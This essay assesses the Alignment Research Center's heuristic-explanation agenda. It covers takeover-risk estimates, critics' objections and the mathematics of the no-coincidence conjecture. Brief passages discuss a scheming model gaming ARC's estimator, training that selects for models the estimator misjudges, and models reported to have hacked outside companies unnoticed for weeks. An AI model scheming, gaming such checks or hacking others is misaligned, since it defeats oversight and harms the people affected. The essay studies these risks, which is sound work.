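The deadline in Christiano's 10 percent estimate is when broadly superhuman AI makes the labour of ARC's researchers obsolete. To reach its most ambitious goals by then, ARC would need methods that find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models that learned from real-world data. It would also have to be able to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that it couldn't answer by sampling.

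This is much lower than his figure for the second bet because ARC also needs to solve the remaining problems in time. If we take "less than 50-50" to mean, for illustration, 40 percent for both bets together, the rest of the project must have about a 25 percent chance, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, says his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20 percent chance, though he put it near zero.

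As an example of the total benefit, Christiano suggests that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The following arithmetic uses his figures:

- 20 − 19.6 = 0.4 percentage points
- 0.4 / 20 = 2 percent of the risk
- 0.4 / 0.10 = 4 percentage points for each success

The last result is an upper limit because the 0.4 points include what Christiano calls smaller paths to impact. It also depends on the assumption that the whole 10 percent is due to ARC's present work. If half of those successes would have happened anyway, each additional success could be worth up to 8 points.

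A four-point reduction is fairly modest if ARC achieves everything it hopes for, since the risk would still be 16 percent. Suppose ARC's method helps only if existing methods break down, and the chance of that is 25 percent whether or not ARC succeeds. The method would then need to prevent a takeover in 4/25, or 16 percent, of those cases to lower the overall risk by four points. Christiano's estimate therefore doesn't require ARC to solve alignment alone, and it leaves plenty of room for developers to ignore the method or use it too late.

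If the total risk starts at 20 percent, most of it may come before ARC's method is ready. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these numbers as statements of subjective belief, not the output of a model. If 15 of the 20 points fall within three years, only 5 come later, and a method that was not ready until then would have to remove 80 percent of the remaining risk to lower the total by 4 points. A reduction of that size is therefore more plausible if ARC could succeed within about three years, or if the total risk is well above 20 percent.

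The total may be higher. In his November lectures he said that a takeover would be roughly 50 percent likely if developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible, although he expected them to be more careful. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over two months he raised his estimated chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds. A higher risk makes a 2 percent cut more valuable, but if the risk is higher because AI is arriving sooner, ARC is less likely to finish in time.

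### If the chance of success is 1 percent

Under the assumptions above, Christiano's estimate is the chance that existing methods break down, times the chance that ARC succeeds, times the share of breakdown cases in which its success prevents a takeover.

0.25 × 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

The total is proportional to each of them. Christiano's range of 20–30 percent for a breakdown gives totals from 0.32 to 0.48 points, a difference that would hardly affect anyone's decision. The chance of success matters much more, because people who have worked at ARC disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. Most of that uncertainty probably comes from the second bet. If ARC's chance of success is 1 percent and all the benefit comes from its ambitious goals, the total falls to 0.04 points, which would lower the risk from 20 percent to 19.96 percent.

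The value of preparation is uncertain too. Starting now has no benefit, however likely success is, if later researchers with AI help would reach the same result just as soon without ARC's work. Christiano says doing the work now "significantly increases" the chance of success, but he doesn't give a number.

Even 0.04 percentage points is a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing an AI takeover, which is a lot for a team of five full-time researchers. But the same people could work on something else, and Christiano's own argument compares ARC with other projects. He says that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would pay off and the risk would fall greatly. For example, fifty projects that each removed 2 percent of the remaining risk would lower it from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If each removed only 0.2 percent, it would still be about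 18 percent. At a 1 percent chance of success, ARC would need other benefits to compete with a good project of a more ordinary kind.

Hilton justifies the work by such benefits. In a reply to Matolcsi, he gave his personal view that the best case for ARC is its intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic explanations that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He finds this a stronger case than ARC's specific safety plan or the hope that a useful technique will turn up along the way. He thinks the framework would very likely be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's parts would be. On this view, ARC's current ideas for using explanations to improve safety are a proof of concept, and researchers could replace them if they turned out to be wrong.

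The table shows how much this could matter. The last column assumes that a quarter of Christiano's 0.4 points comes from benefits that do not depend on the ambitious goals. He gives no such breakdown, so the quarter is only an illustration.

| Chance of achieving the ambitious goals | Points of risk removed if all the benefit comes from those goals | Points removed if a quarter of the 0.4 comes from other benefits |
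|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.1 |

If the chance of full success is 1 percent, most of the total in the last column comes from the other benefits. The case for ARC would then depend mainly on whether a framework like Hilton's could be useful without the rest of the plan.

Matolcsi doubted that it could. He replied that ARC could not apply its methods to arbitrary networks without dealing with facts that models learn from data but their computations cannot explain. Hilton discussed this with others and came to agree that no realistic use of the methods in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the chance of a precisely defined catastrophe on precisely defined inputs, which Hilton did not find especially compelling. He still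 thought it would be easier to develop the explanations first, but said ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

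## Why critics think the bet is a poor one

David Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical that its agenda could work. He puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0 percent. He worries most about facts learned from data. He also doubts that ARC could use explanations, even if it had them, to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe or to flag good results reached for the wrong reasons.

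Matolcsi knew the plan well, but not as well as he wanted to. Soon after joining ARC, he volunteered to write about it publicly, and ARC kept supporting him even when his writing turned out mostly negative. He put the work off for more than a year because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. He admits they may have had solutions he didn't understand. But if a full-time researcher could not restate the plan after a year, it was probably vaguer than its originators thought.

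### Why Matolcsi says zero

Most of Matolcsi's objections concern how hard the work is rather than whether it is possible. He thinks that ARC's goal is extremely ambitious, that ARC had "close to nothing" so far, and that nobody knew even roughly what the finished thing should look like. For example, ARC would need a formal language for heuristic arguments. Mathematicians have long used such arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them like those that exist for proofs. He thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and ARC would then still have to apply it to neural networks.

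He used to compare the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The empirical and mathematical researchers were laying the first bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks. The conceptual researchers were already laying the road in New York by working out how to use heuristic explanations without knowing what one would look like. His colleagues were less pessimistic about the rate of progress and the size of the gap.

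Matolcsi knows that "about 0 percent" may sound overconfident, and says he is nervous about it. He refuses to give a small positive number just to be modest, because the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success would seem to oblige him to work at ARC. Philosophers call this kind of trap Pascal's mugging, in which a victim hands over his wallet because he can't quite rule out the mugger's promise of an enormous reward. Matolcsi therefore bases his estimate on his own understanding of the plan.

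This is a reason for not letting the stakes decide everything, but it isn't evidence about ARC. He could also have accepted that there was a small chance of success and still left. On the assumptions used earlier for Christiano's estimate, a 0.1 percent chance of success would lower the risk of takeover by 0.004 percentage points. If a team of the same size could lower the risk by 0.01 points by improving a developer's monitoring, it should do that instead. His figure is best read as a claim that the chance is too low to compete with other work, which is less extreme and easier to defend.

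He does think there is a decent chance that the research will produce a neat empirical technique along the way, much as mechanistic interpretability produced sparse autoencoders. (A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at a time.) In his view, ARC's daily work was already largely similar to interpretability research, so others should judge its results by the same standards and not mark ARC down for also having a grand plan that failed. But he considers it a poor strategy to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to work in the hope of by-products, and believes that ARC's researchers would do something else if they shared his pessimism.

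He has also described results that would change his mind. When he left, ARC was trying to explain small networks that do exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. If one method could explain several such networks, each doing a different task, he would be extremely impressed and have some hope of explaining realistic models. An explanation for a single task would impress him too, but he would want to see the details before changing his view much.

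Matolcsi was judging the agenda as it stood in early 2025. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says that the critique came before much of what is now central to the work. Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of his questions, and that the new answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong. He conceded that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious, because they move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Christiano's reply answers the complaint that the plan was too vague to assess, but if anything strengthens the complaint that it was too ambitious. Matolcsi thanked him and said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

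### Whether independence is the right foundation

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, criticised the plan's starting point. Hilton's 2024 overview included a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom, aligned AI at the top and the uses of explanations in between. Vaintrob agreed that heuristic arguments were worth studying and liked much of the rest of the diagram, but he did not think ARC had shown that everything else should rest on heuristic arguments.

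Vaintrob compared this to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's belief that a theory of all physics can be built from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules. Anyone who shares the belief can draw a diagram in which cellular automata lead to great advances across science. Cellular automata may well be interesting, but the diagram doesn't show that physics is built on them. Similarly, Vaintrob saw little evidence that the best language for explaining networks would come from assumptions about which quantities are independent.

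He asked, for example, what ARC would assume about the parts of an image network that produce the random-looking texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no guess, and he thought a healthy field would have some ideas at this level. He also pointed out that surprise accounting measures how good an explanation is but doesn't provide a way to find one.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began the work, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation to replace the stories that interpretability researchers tell about a network's parts. He was less attached to particular versions of that notion, and said that in hindsight ARC had focused too much on the most specific one. He admitted that many outsiders would group ARC with Wolfram, though he hoped ARC's claims were less overstated.

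Vaintrob's deeper disagreement was about worst-case reasoning. ARC avoids relying on regularities in today's networks because training might remove them. Vaintrob thinks this is a good reason to distrust some assumptions but not others. If a method requires some quantity in the network to be exactly zero, the slightest change during training would break it, but if the quantity only has to be positive and is currently 1, many small changes make no difference. Vaintrob says many of the most fruitful assumptions in physics are of the second kind, and that physicists found them by studying real systems such as magnets and generalizing from them. He expects mathematics developed for networks close to real ones to be more elegant than mathematics that assumes nothing, even allowing for some pressure towards misalignment.

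ARC accepts part of this criticism, admitting that its method can miss helpful structure in real networks. A robust assumption would not give ARC the worst-case guarantee it wants, since a large enough change could still break it. But Vaintrob expects such a break to be noticeable, and Christiano himself expects AI systems to change little on the way to superhuman ability. If both are right, the regularities of present networks are a better guide to future ones than ARC's method allows.

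Existing interpretability methods, the obvious alternative, also have serious problems. Hilton had written that interpretability had done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was too demanding a test for a young science, since by that standard Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops. Another commenter replied that sparse autoencoders would score roughly zero if judged by how much of a model's performance human-written explanations account for. Vaintrob agreed, but still thought it meaningful that these tools find parts that people can interpret more easily.

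### What Vaintrob took back

Vaintrob also used to think ARC was wrong to look for one language that covers both logic and statistics. Primes often behave like random numbers, but he didn't see that as a reason to expect a combined theory. He compared it to expecting a combined theory of chemistry and information theory because DNA is interesting to both fields. After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that he had been wrong about this.

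He had missed the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a surprising mathematical or computational fact always has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Suppose a circuit almost never outputs 1. It might output 1 only when it finds a counterexample to some theorem, and the theorem is true. Or it might output 1 only when a scrambling procedure turns the input into a string of 100 zeros, which has a 1 in 2^100 chance of happening if the scrambling behaves randomly. A theory of why circuits have surprising properties needs logic to explain the first case and statistics to explain the second.

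He became more optimistic about ARC's ideas as a result, but kept several reservations. He thought that limits from logic and cryptography almost certainly defeat the most ambitious versions of the principle, and that ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that the field is very productive. He wanted ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems, and understood that it was already moving in that direction. He no longer claimed that the theory had no real subject, but he still had doubts about building a complete safety plan on it.

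In the more recent *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a mathematics postdoc who is moving into AI safety treats these two issues separately, asking whether there is tractable mathematical work to do and whether it would matter if the programme succeeded. In the title, the postdoc calls the mathematics solid and the safety side unclear. The postdoc discloses having applied unsuccessfully to work with ARC through MATS, but says they mostly reached these conclusions before the rejection.

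### What else the researchers could do

Someone could accept all of Christiano's views about the theory and still think that ARC's researchers should work on something else. He concedes one of the main reasons himself, which is that developers may apply existing methods badly even in the 70–80 percent of cases where those methods could work. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he says that developers could significantly reduce this risk by pushing the methods much harder, and that trying to reduce it is the default for a technical person.

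Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to this. The reader who thought Christiano too optimistic about existing methods complained that developers supervise their most advanced models so poorly that they took weeks to notice that the models were hacking outside companies. But the delay also suggests that more competent monitoring would help, and that requires no new theory.

A rough calculation shows how much ordinary work would have to achieve to match ARC. If the overall chance of takeover is 25 percent, existing methods break down in 25 percent of cases, and half of those breakdowns end in takeover, then breakdowns account for 12.5 percentage points of the risk and bad implementation for the other 12.5. In Christiano's example, ARC's total benefit was 0.4 points. Ordinary work would match that by cutting the risk from bad implementation by 3.2 percent. If ARC has a 1 percent chance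 of success and no other benefits, a cut of about 0.3 percent would be enough.

Removing 3.2 percent of that risk would be a remarkable achievement for five people, especially as most alignment researchers already work on existing methods. Removing 0.3 percent sounds much more achievable, at least for people with influence inside a large developer. How much ARC's researchers could help also depends on why implementation would fail. They could help if developers lack skilled people, but a few more theorists would make little difference if developers are in too much of a hurry to use the methods they have. Mathematicians who are good at ARC's problems may also be worse at building monitoring systems.

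Trying the approach takes fairly few resources for now, because the team is small and a failure may well become clear within a year. But Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly. Unless ARC has good results by then, the argument that its researchers could do more useful work elsewhere will apply more strongly to the twentieth researcher than to the fifth.

Another reader questioned whether ARC's bet is separate from other attempts to understand and shape how models generalise, which Christiano had described as likely to fail together. Christiano answered that ARC, unlike the others, wants to penalise bad behaviour in unseen situations directly, but he accepted part of the point. ARC can describe the real world only with hypotheses learned from data. Its method would not depend on the model itself generalising in a friendly way, but it would depend on those hypotheses generalising well, which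 makes it a less independent backup than a purely mathematical method would be.

### Can weights show whether a model is aligned?

A reader commenting on the same post argued that ARC is studying the wrong thing, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the circumstances, not a property of the model's computation. To decide whether an employee who departed from a manager's instructions did what the manager wanted, one would have to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether there was time to ask. The same action could be helpful in one case and negligent in another, and a complete account of the employee's brain would not show which it was. The reader thinks that a complete account of a model's weights would likewise not show whether the model is aligned.

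The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system had opened data it should not have or taken an irreversible step without confirmation. Someone would still have to choose which properties mattered.

Another reader suggested that ARC might be solving only part of the problem. Understanding a network could reveal how it will behave in new situations, but people would still have to define what they care about in its behaviour. This fits Christiano's test for a takeover attempt, described elsewhere, which is whether investigators would find something horribly wrong. The investigators would supply the standards, so ARC would not have to find them in the weights. Because of this, and because few people would disagree about whether a coup was a misunderstanding, the objection is weaker against the plan for preventing takeovers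 than against any hope of making a model do what its users really want.

It is hard to make an estimate refer to the right thing. Another reader took mathematical statements whose truth a computer had checked and wrote them in several formal and everyday styles. The reader then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise the correct label. The probe worked well within one style, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the wording changed and the meaning stayed nearly the same, apparently because it had learned something about the style. The experiment was very small, and a probe is much cruder than the explanations ARC wants, but a detector for "the diamond is in the vault" could fail in the same way, by following the footage or the trainers' labels instead of the diamond's location.

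Other readers asked whether the agenda would cover AI systems that keep learning after release, or many agents interacting over long periods, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano makes only limited claims about the future. He told Matolcsi that there is no guarantee an aligned AI will align any further AI it builds. ARC is trying to find a method for aligning current kinds of AI systems, and its successors, human or AI, could then use that method.

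### Could training defeat the explanations?

Christiano would check ARC's finished method against models that try to game it, including a schemer that aims for a low penalty only as a step towards takeover. But training could defeat an estimator even if no model were trying to fool it.

Suppose developers train 1,000 versions of a model, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their estimator gets this risk right for 999 versions and returns zero for the other. If the developers keep the version with the lowest estimate, they will pick the one that the estimator got wrong. Gradient descent selects in a similar way among far more possibilities. Cumulant propagation already makes errors that gradient descent could exploit, such as an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square, which cannot be negative. Training that rewards low estimates would favour any change that makes such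 an error larger.

Developers could avoid some of this by using the estimate only as a final check. But if they retrained every model that failed until one passed, they would again be selecting for models that the estimator gets wrong, though more slowly. The last step of ARC's plan therefore needs an estimator that is accurate both on ordinary networks and on the networks that training against it produces. Christiano's worst-case standard would require this, but ARC does not yet have a finished algorithm to test.

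### Could explanations speed up AI?

Another objection, from a reader commenting on *Returning to ARC*, is that success could be dangerous. If ARC can find greatly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform intellectual feats, people could probably use them to build systems that perform the same feats much more efficiently. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues more generally that a trained network is a tangled mess, inefficient and sometimes self-defeating, and that whoever untangles it enough to control its aims will also see how to make it more capable. The essay's guess is that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

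The word "compressed" does not fit ARC's present plan well. Christiano told Matolcsi that a network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation about as large, and he told another reader that ARC wants exhaustive, fine-grained understanding. Such an explanation would not give developers a smaller model or design principles that they could read.

ARC's research might help developers train models with less computation. ARC hopes to estimate a model's performance using less computation than it takes to run the model on examples. Christiano has said that a good understanding of a chess network should make it possible to estimate how a change to its weights would affect how well its judgements match the results of games. Training relies on similar information, which developers now get by running the network many times.

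ARC cannot yet explain the simplest trained networks, so this danger is some way off. If the work succeeds, though, the commercial use may be ready before the safety use. Training a more capable model requires a measure of performance, and developers already have many. The safety use also requires a catastrophe detector, which nobody has built.

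## Does every surprising fact about a computation have a short explanation?

ARC's researchers believe that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation. They base this on the no-coincidence principle, which Matolcsi calls the cornerstone of the agenda. The principle comes from the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers tried to work out why mathematicians are so sure of things that nobody has proved.

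Gowers gives the example of π. Nobody can rule out that all its digits beyond some point are 0s and 1s, but mathematicians are confident that each of the ten digits appears a tenth of the time in the long run. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. When he wrote, people had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. His argument relies on the general rule that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

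Gowers also gives a coincidence that did turn out to have a reason. The number e^(π√163), whose definition looks arbitrary, is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. It would be extremely unlikely to be that close by chance. Number theorists can explain it by writing the number as a series that begins 640,320³ + 744 and whose later terms are all extremely small.

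Gowers bases the rule on mathematical experience and applies it only to statements that are natural enough. ARC's version is stronger because it covers any computation, however artificial, and adds that the explanation is not much longer than the statement. Experience supports this version less, since mathematicians mostly study natural statements and may never notice coincidences that have no reason.

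ARC also needs a way to decide which facts are surprising, and Hilton hopes to use a statement's complexity rather than mathematicians' taste. For example, ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each had a 1 percent chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck, so finding a true one would need no explanation. But a true statement that had only a one in a billion chance would need an explanation. A statement about a neural network has to include the network's weights, so an explanation containing a trillion numbers can still count as short if the network has about a trillion weights.

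### Twin primes as the model case

The argument for infinitely many twin primes is ARC's standard example of a short explanation that is not a proof. One estimates how many twin primes there are by presuming that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, then corrects the estimate for each small prime.

A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, so if x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. The estimate therefore has to be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. The same calculation gives 15/16 for the prime 5. Together with the doubling for the prime 2, these factors multiply to about 1.41, and the remaining primes bring the product down to about 1.32. According to Gowers, the number of twin primes closely matches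 this kind of prediction as far as anyone has tested it.

Matolcsi expects a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes to be incredibly long and complicated, but the heuristic argument that we should expect infinitely many takes only a few lines. If twin primes ran out, it would be an outrageous coincidence, and there would have to be a reason, as there is for why pairs of primes that differ by 1 run out.

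Chebyshev's bias is a less obvious case. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic understanding of why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Neyman's conjecture

People disagree about whether the principle is true, and it is hard to argue about because it is so informal. The Alignment Research Center therefore formulated a precise version in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

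The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits so that no two inputs give the same output. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and computes one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

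Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, each of these has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance of having none is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^2n) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which for n = 20 is about one in 10^455,000. Neyman's recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of this size, so we would not expect even one of them to have the property by luck.

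Some circuits do have it, though. One that simply flips every bit turns n zeros into n ones, and its structure makes the reason obvious. Neyman conjectures that there is always a reason of some kind and that a computer can check it. More exactly, he conjectures that there is an algorithm V, called a verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of advice and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It must meet two conditions:

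- For every circuit with the rare property, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice is the explanation, and V checks it as a proof checker checks a proof. But V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no other visible structure. Only the other 2n bits matter, so there are 2^n relevant inputs, each with a 2^−n chance of ending in zeros again. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. It is therefore not much of a coincidence for such a circuit to have the property, so pointing out the unchanged bits has to be enough to make V accept. V will then wrongly accept the other 63 percent of these circuits, but this is harmless because they are a tiny share of random circuits.

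ARC tried simpler versions first. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit mostly give a constant output, so a constant output is not surprising, and a verifier could also recognise most such circuits by trying a few inputs. In another, the coincidence was that a graph has far more triangles than expected. ARC could prove this version, but only because graphs are so simple that the result is not interesting.

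The reversible version assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Cryptographers make similar assumptions. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues use one in a method for scrambling a circuit through many small random changes that preserve its behaviour. Their assumption builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. Scrambling the bit-flipping circuit until it looked random would not refute ARC's conjecture, because a list of the changes would be valid advice. V could undo them one at a time and recognise the original. The conjecture requires only that such advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

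### How close it is to something almost nobody believes

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, you can prove that a circuit sometimes outputs 1 by giving an input for which it does. coNP is the class for which a "no" has such a proof. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different. If they were the same, every circuit that never outputs 1 would have a short proof that it never does.

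Proving that a reversible circuit has the rare property is at least as hard as proving that an ordinary circuit never outputs 1. Given any circuit D that takes n bits and outputs one bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks x, y and z that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the rare property if and only if D never outputs 1.

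If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, instead of 99 percent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC does not believe that NP = coNP, and Gowers calls it an extraordinary consequence in his essay. The conjecture's plausibility therefore depends on the remaining 1 percent, which makes V's task much easier. V can accept any circuit with a suspicious structure, such as an unusual mix of gates, without working out whether the structure produces the property. ARC's researchers find this difference convincing, but one of them acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

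*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a partial result on how much the 1 percent matters. The method translates each circuit into another circuit and runs V on both. If the original has the rare property, so does the translation, and V can accept both. If V wrongly accepts an original that lacks the property, the translation lacks it too, so the second run can catch the error. If V rejects half of the translations in such cases, the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and after ten rounds it is about 0.001 percent.

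The result depends on an unproved assumption that V rejects at least some fixed share of the translations each time. The verifier's running time may also grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With a fast enough verifier, the error could become smaller than one circuit in the whole collection, so V would never be wrong and NP would equal coNP. The author thinks the assumption is quite reasonable and is inclined to believe that the conjecture is false. An ARC researcher replied that there is unlikely to be a fairly easy proof that the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP. If the assumption is right, ARC's 99 percent requirement weakens the conjecture less than it seems to, which is a reason to have less confidence in the conjecture.

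### From circuits to neural networks

ARC is interested in circuits only as a simple model for neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. They needed networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a seemingly outrageous coincidence might be quite likely.

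Ordinary ReLU networks don't work because a ReLU's average output is above zero, which makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike at each layer. In a very wide random network, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so almost all inputs produce nearly the same output.

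Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the correlation shrinks toward zero through the layers if and only if the function in each unit is nonlinear and has an average of zero for inputs from a standard bell curve. A ReLU meets this condition once its average output, about 0.399, is subtracted. With this change, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

The new rare property proposed for these networks is that no input in a certain set makes all the outputs negative. If the n outputs are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, a given input makes them all negative with probability 2^−n. For a large enough set of inputs, it would be an outrageous coincidence if no input did this.

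This gives researchers a neural-network version of the conjecture, but it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Unlike the networks that developers use, these have random weights, and for most choices of function their width has to grow exponentially with their depth. Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models.

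The second inference is less certain than the first. In the personal notes *refuting NCP*, a sceptic expects the principle to hold for many "squishy" systems, roughly those that someone could compress, but not in general. Training may produce mostly such systems, in which case ARC could be wrong about circuits in general but right about the networks it cares about. It would need a new argument for the claim about networks.

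### The Hadamard conjecture

ARC's researchers also tested the informal principle on famous theorems and conjectures. Matolcsi says they could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that didn't seem much more complex than the statement, but he lists three cases that worry him.

The Basel problem asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is π²/6. It is surprising to find π in a sum that has no obvious connection with circles. Leonhard Euler's explanation treats (sin x)/x as a polynomial with infinitely many factors, one for each place where it is zero:

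(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives an x² coefficient of −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). The usual series for (sin x)/x begins 1 − x²/6. Equating the two coefficients gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. This explanation is short by most standards, but it is longer than the statement it explains, and its length would also have to include the facts about sines it relies on.

Jacobi's four-square theorem gives the number of ways to write a whole number n as the sum of four squares, counting different orders and signs separately. The number is 8 times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. For n = 2, this gives 8 × (1 + 2) = 24. A simple argument about the volume of a four-dimensional ball shows that the number of ways is about π²n on average, but it does not explain why the exact formula holds for every n. Matolcsi isn't convinced that the simplest explanations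 of these two theorems are as simple as the theorems. Nobody can measure the complexity of the explanations without a formal language for them, so neither theorem is much evidence against ARC's bet.

The Hadamard conjecture is harder to dismiss. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Its size must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. Matolcsi reports that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

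A rough calculation shows why it needs one. There are 2^256 ways to fill a 16 × 16 grid. Two random rows agree in exactly half their places with probability 0.196, and there are 120 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be

2^256 × 0.196^120,

or about one in 60 million. For larger grids, the estimate is much smaller still. Yet 16 × 16 Hadamard matrices exist, and there is a simple reason. If H is a Hadamard matrix, putting three copies of H and one copy of −H in a square gives another that is twice the size. This explains sizes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, but it doesn't explain the other multiples of 4.

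If the Hadamard conjecture is true, the naive estimate is wrong for infinitely many sizes, and the no-coincidence principle implies that this has a short explanation. ARC has to believe either that this explanation exists but nobody has found it, or that the conjecture is false and some multiple of 4 has no Hadamard matrix. Matolcsi calls this "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda".

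The Hadamard conjecture is a problem for the stronger, informal principle, which compares the length of an explanation with the length of the statement it explains. Stating that there is a Hadamard matrix of size 1,000 takes one line, but writing one down takes a million entries. The Hadamard conjecture does not directly affect Neyman's conjecture, because if a Hadamard matrix of size n exists, writing down its n² entries is a proof of polynomial length. The rare property of circuits in Neyman's conjecture is harder to prove because it says that something does not exist.

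ARC needs something closer to the strong version. If explanations grew as the square of a network's size, which is still polynomial, a network with a trillion weights would need an explanation with 10^24 parts, far too many to be useful in practice. Neyman thinks his conjecture probably remains true if the length of the advice must be nearly proportional to the size of the circuit. That version would be more relevant to ARC's plan but is more likely to be false.

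### What would refute the principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that if Neyman's conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. But it is unlikely to get a clear answer soon. If NP equalled coNP, there would be a verifier that never made a mistake, and the conjecture would be true. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP are different, which would also settle P versus NP, the famous question of whether finding an answer can be harder than checking it. ARC does not expect a proof either, because it thinks a true conjecture would probably be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the rare property by luck.

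Giving a counterexample also seems self-defeating, because an argument that a particular circuit has the property might itself be the missing explanation. Neyman answers that a disproof could show that every possible verifier misses some circuit with the property, without identifying any such circuit.

Researchers could still look for weaker evidence. For n = 20, a computer can check for the rare property by running the circuit on all trillion relevant inputs, and luck would not plausibly explain the property at that size. If a search found a circuit with the property, and experts who studied it for years could see no reason for it, this would count against ARC's view. Much smaller circuits would be less useful because, for n = 10, so many circuits are possible that a vast number should have the property by luck. ARC has experimented with small reversible circuits, and Neyman says that those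 made by one suggested method had an obvious structure that explained the property. This only mildly supports ARC's view, because a small circuit has less room for a structure that is hard to see.

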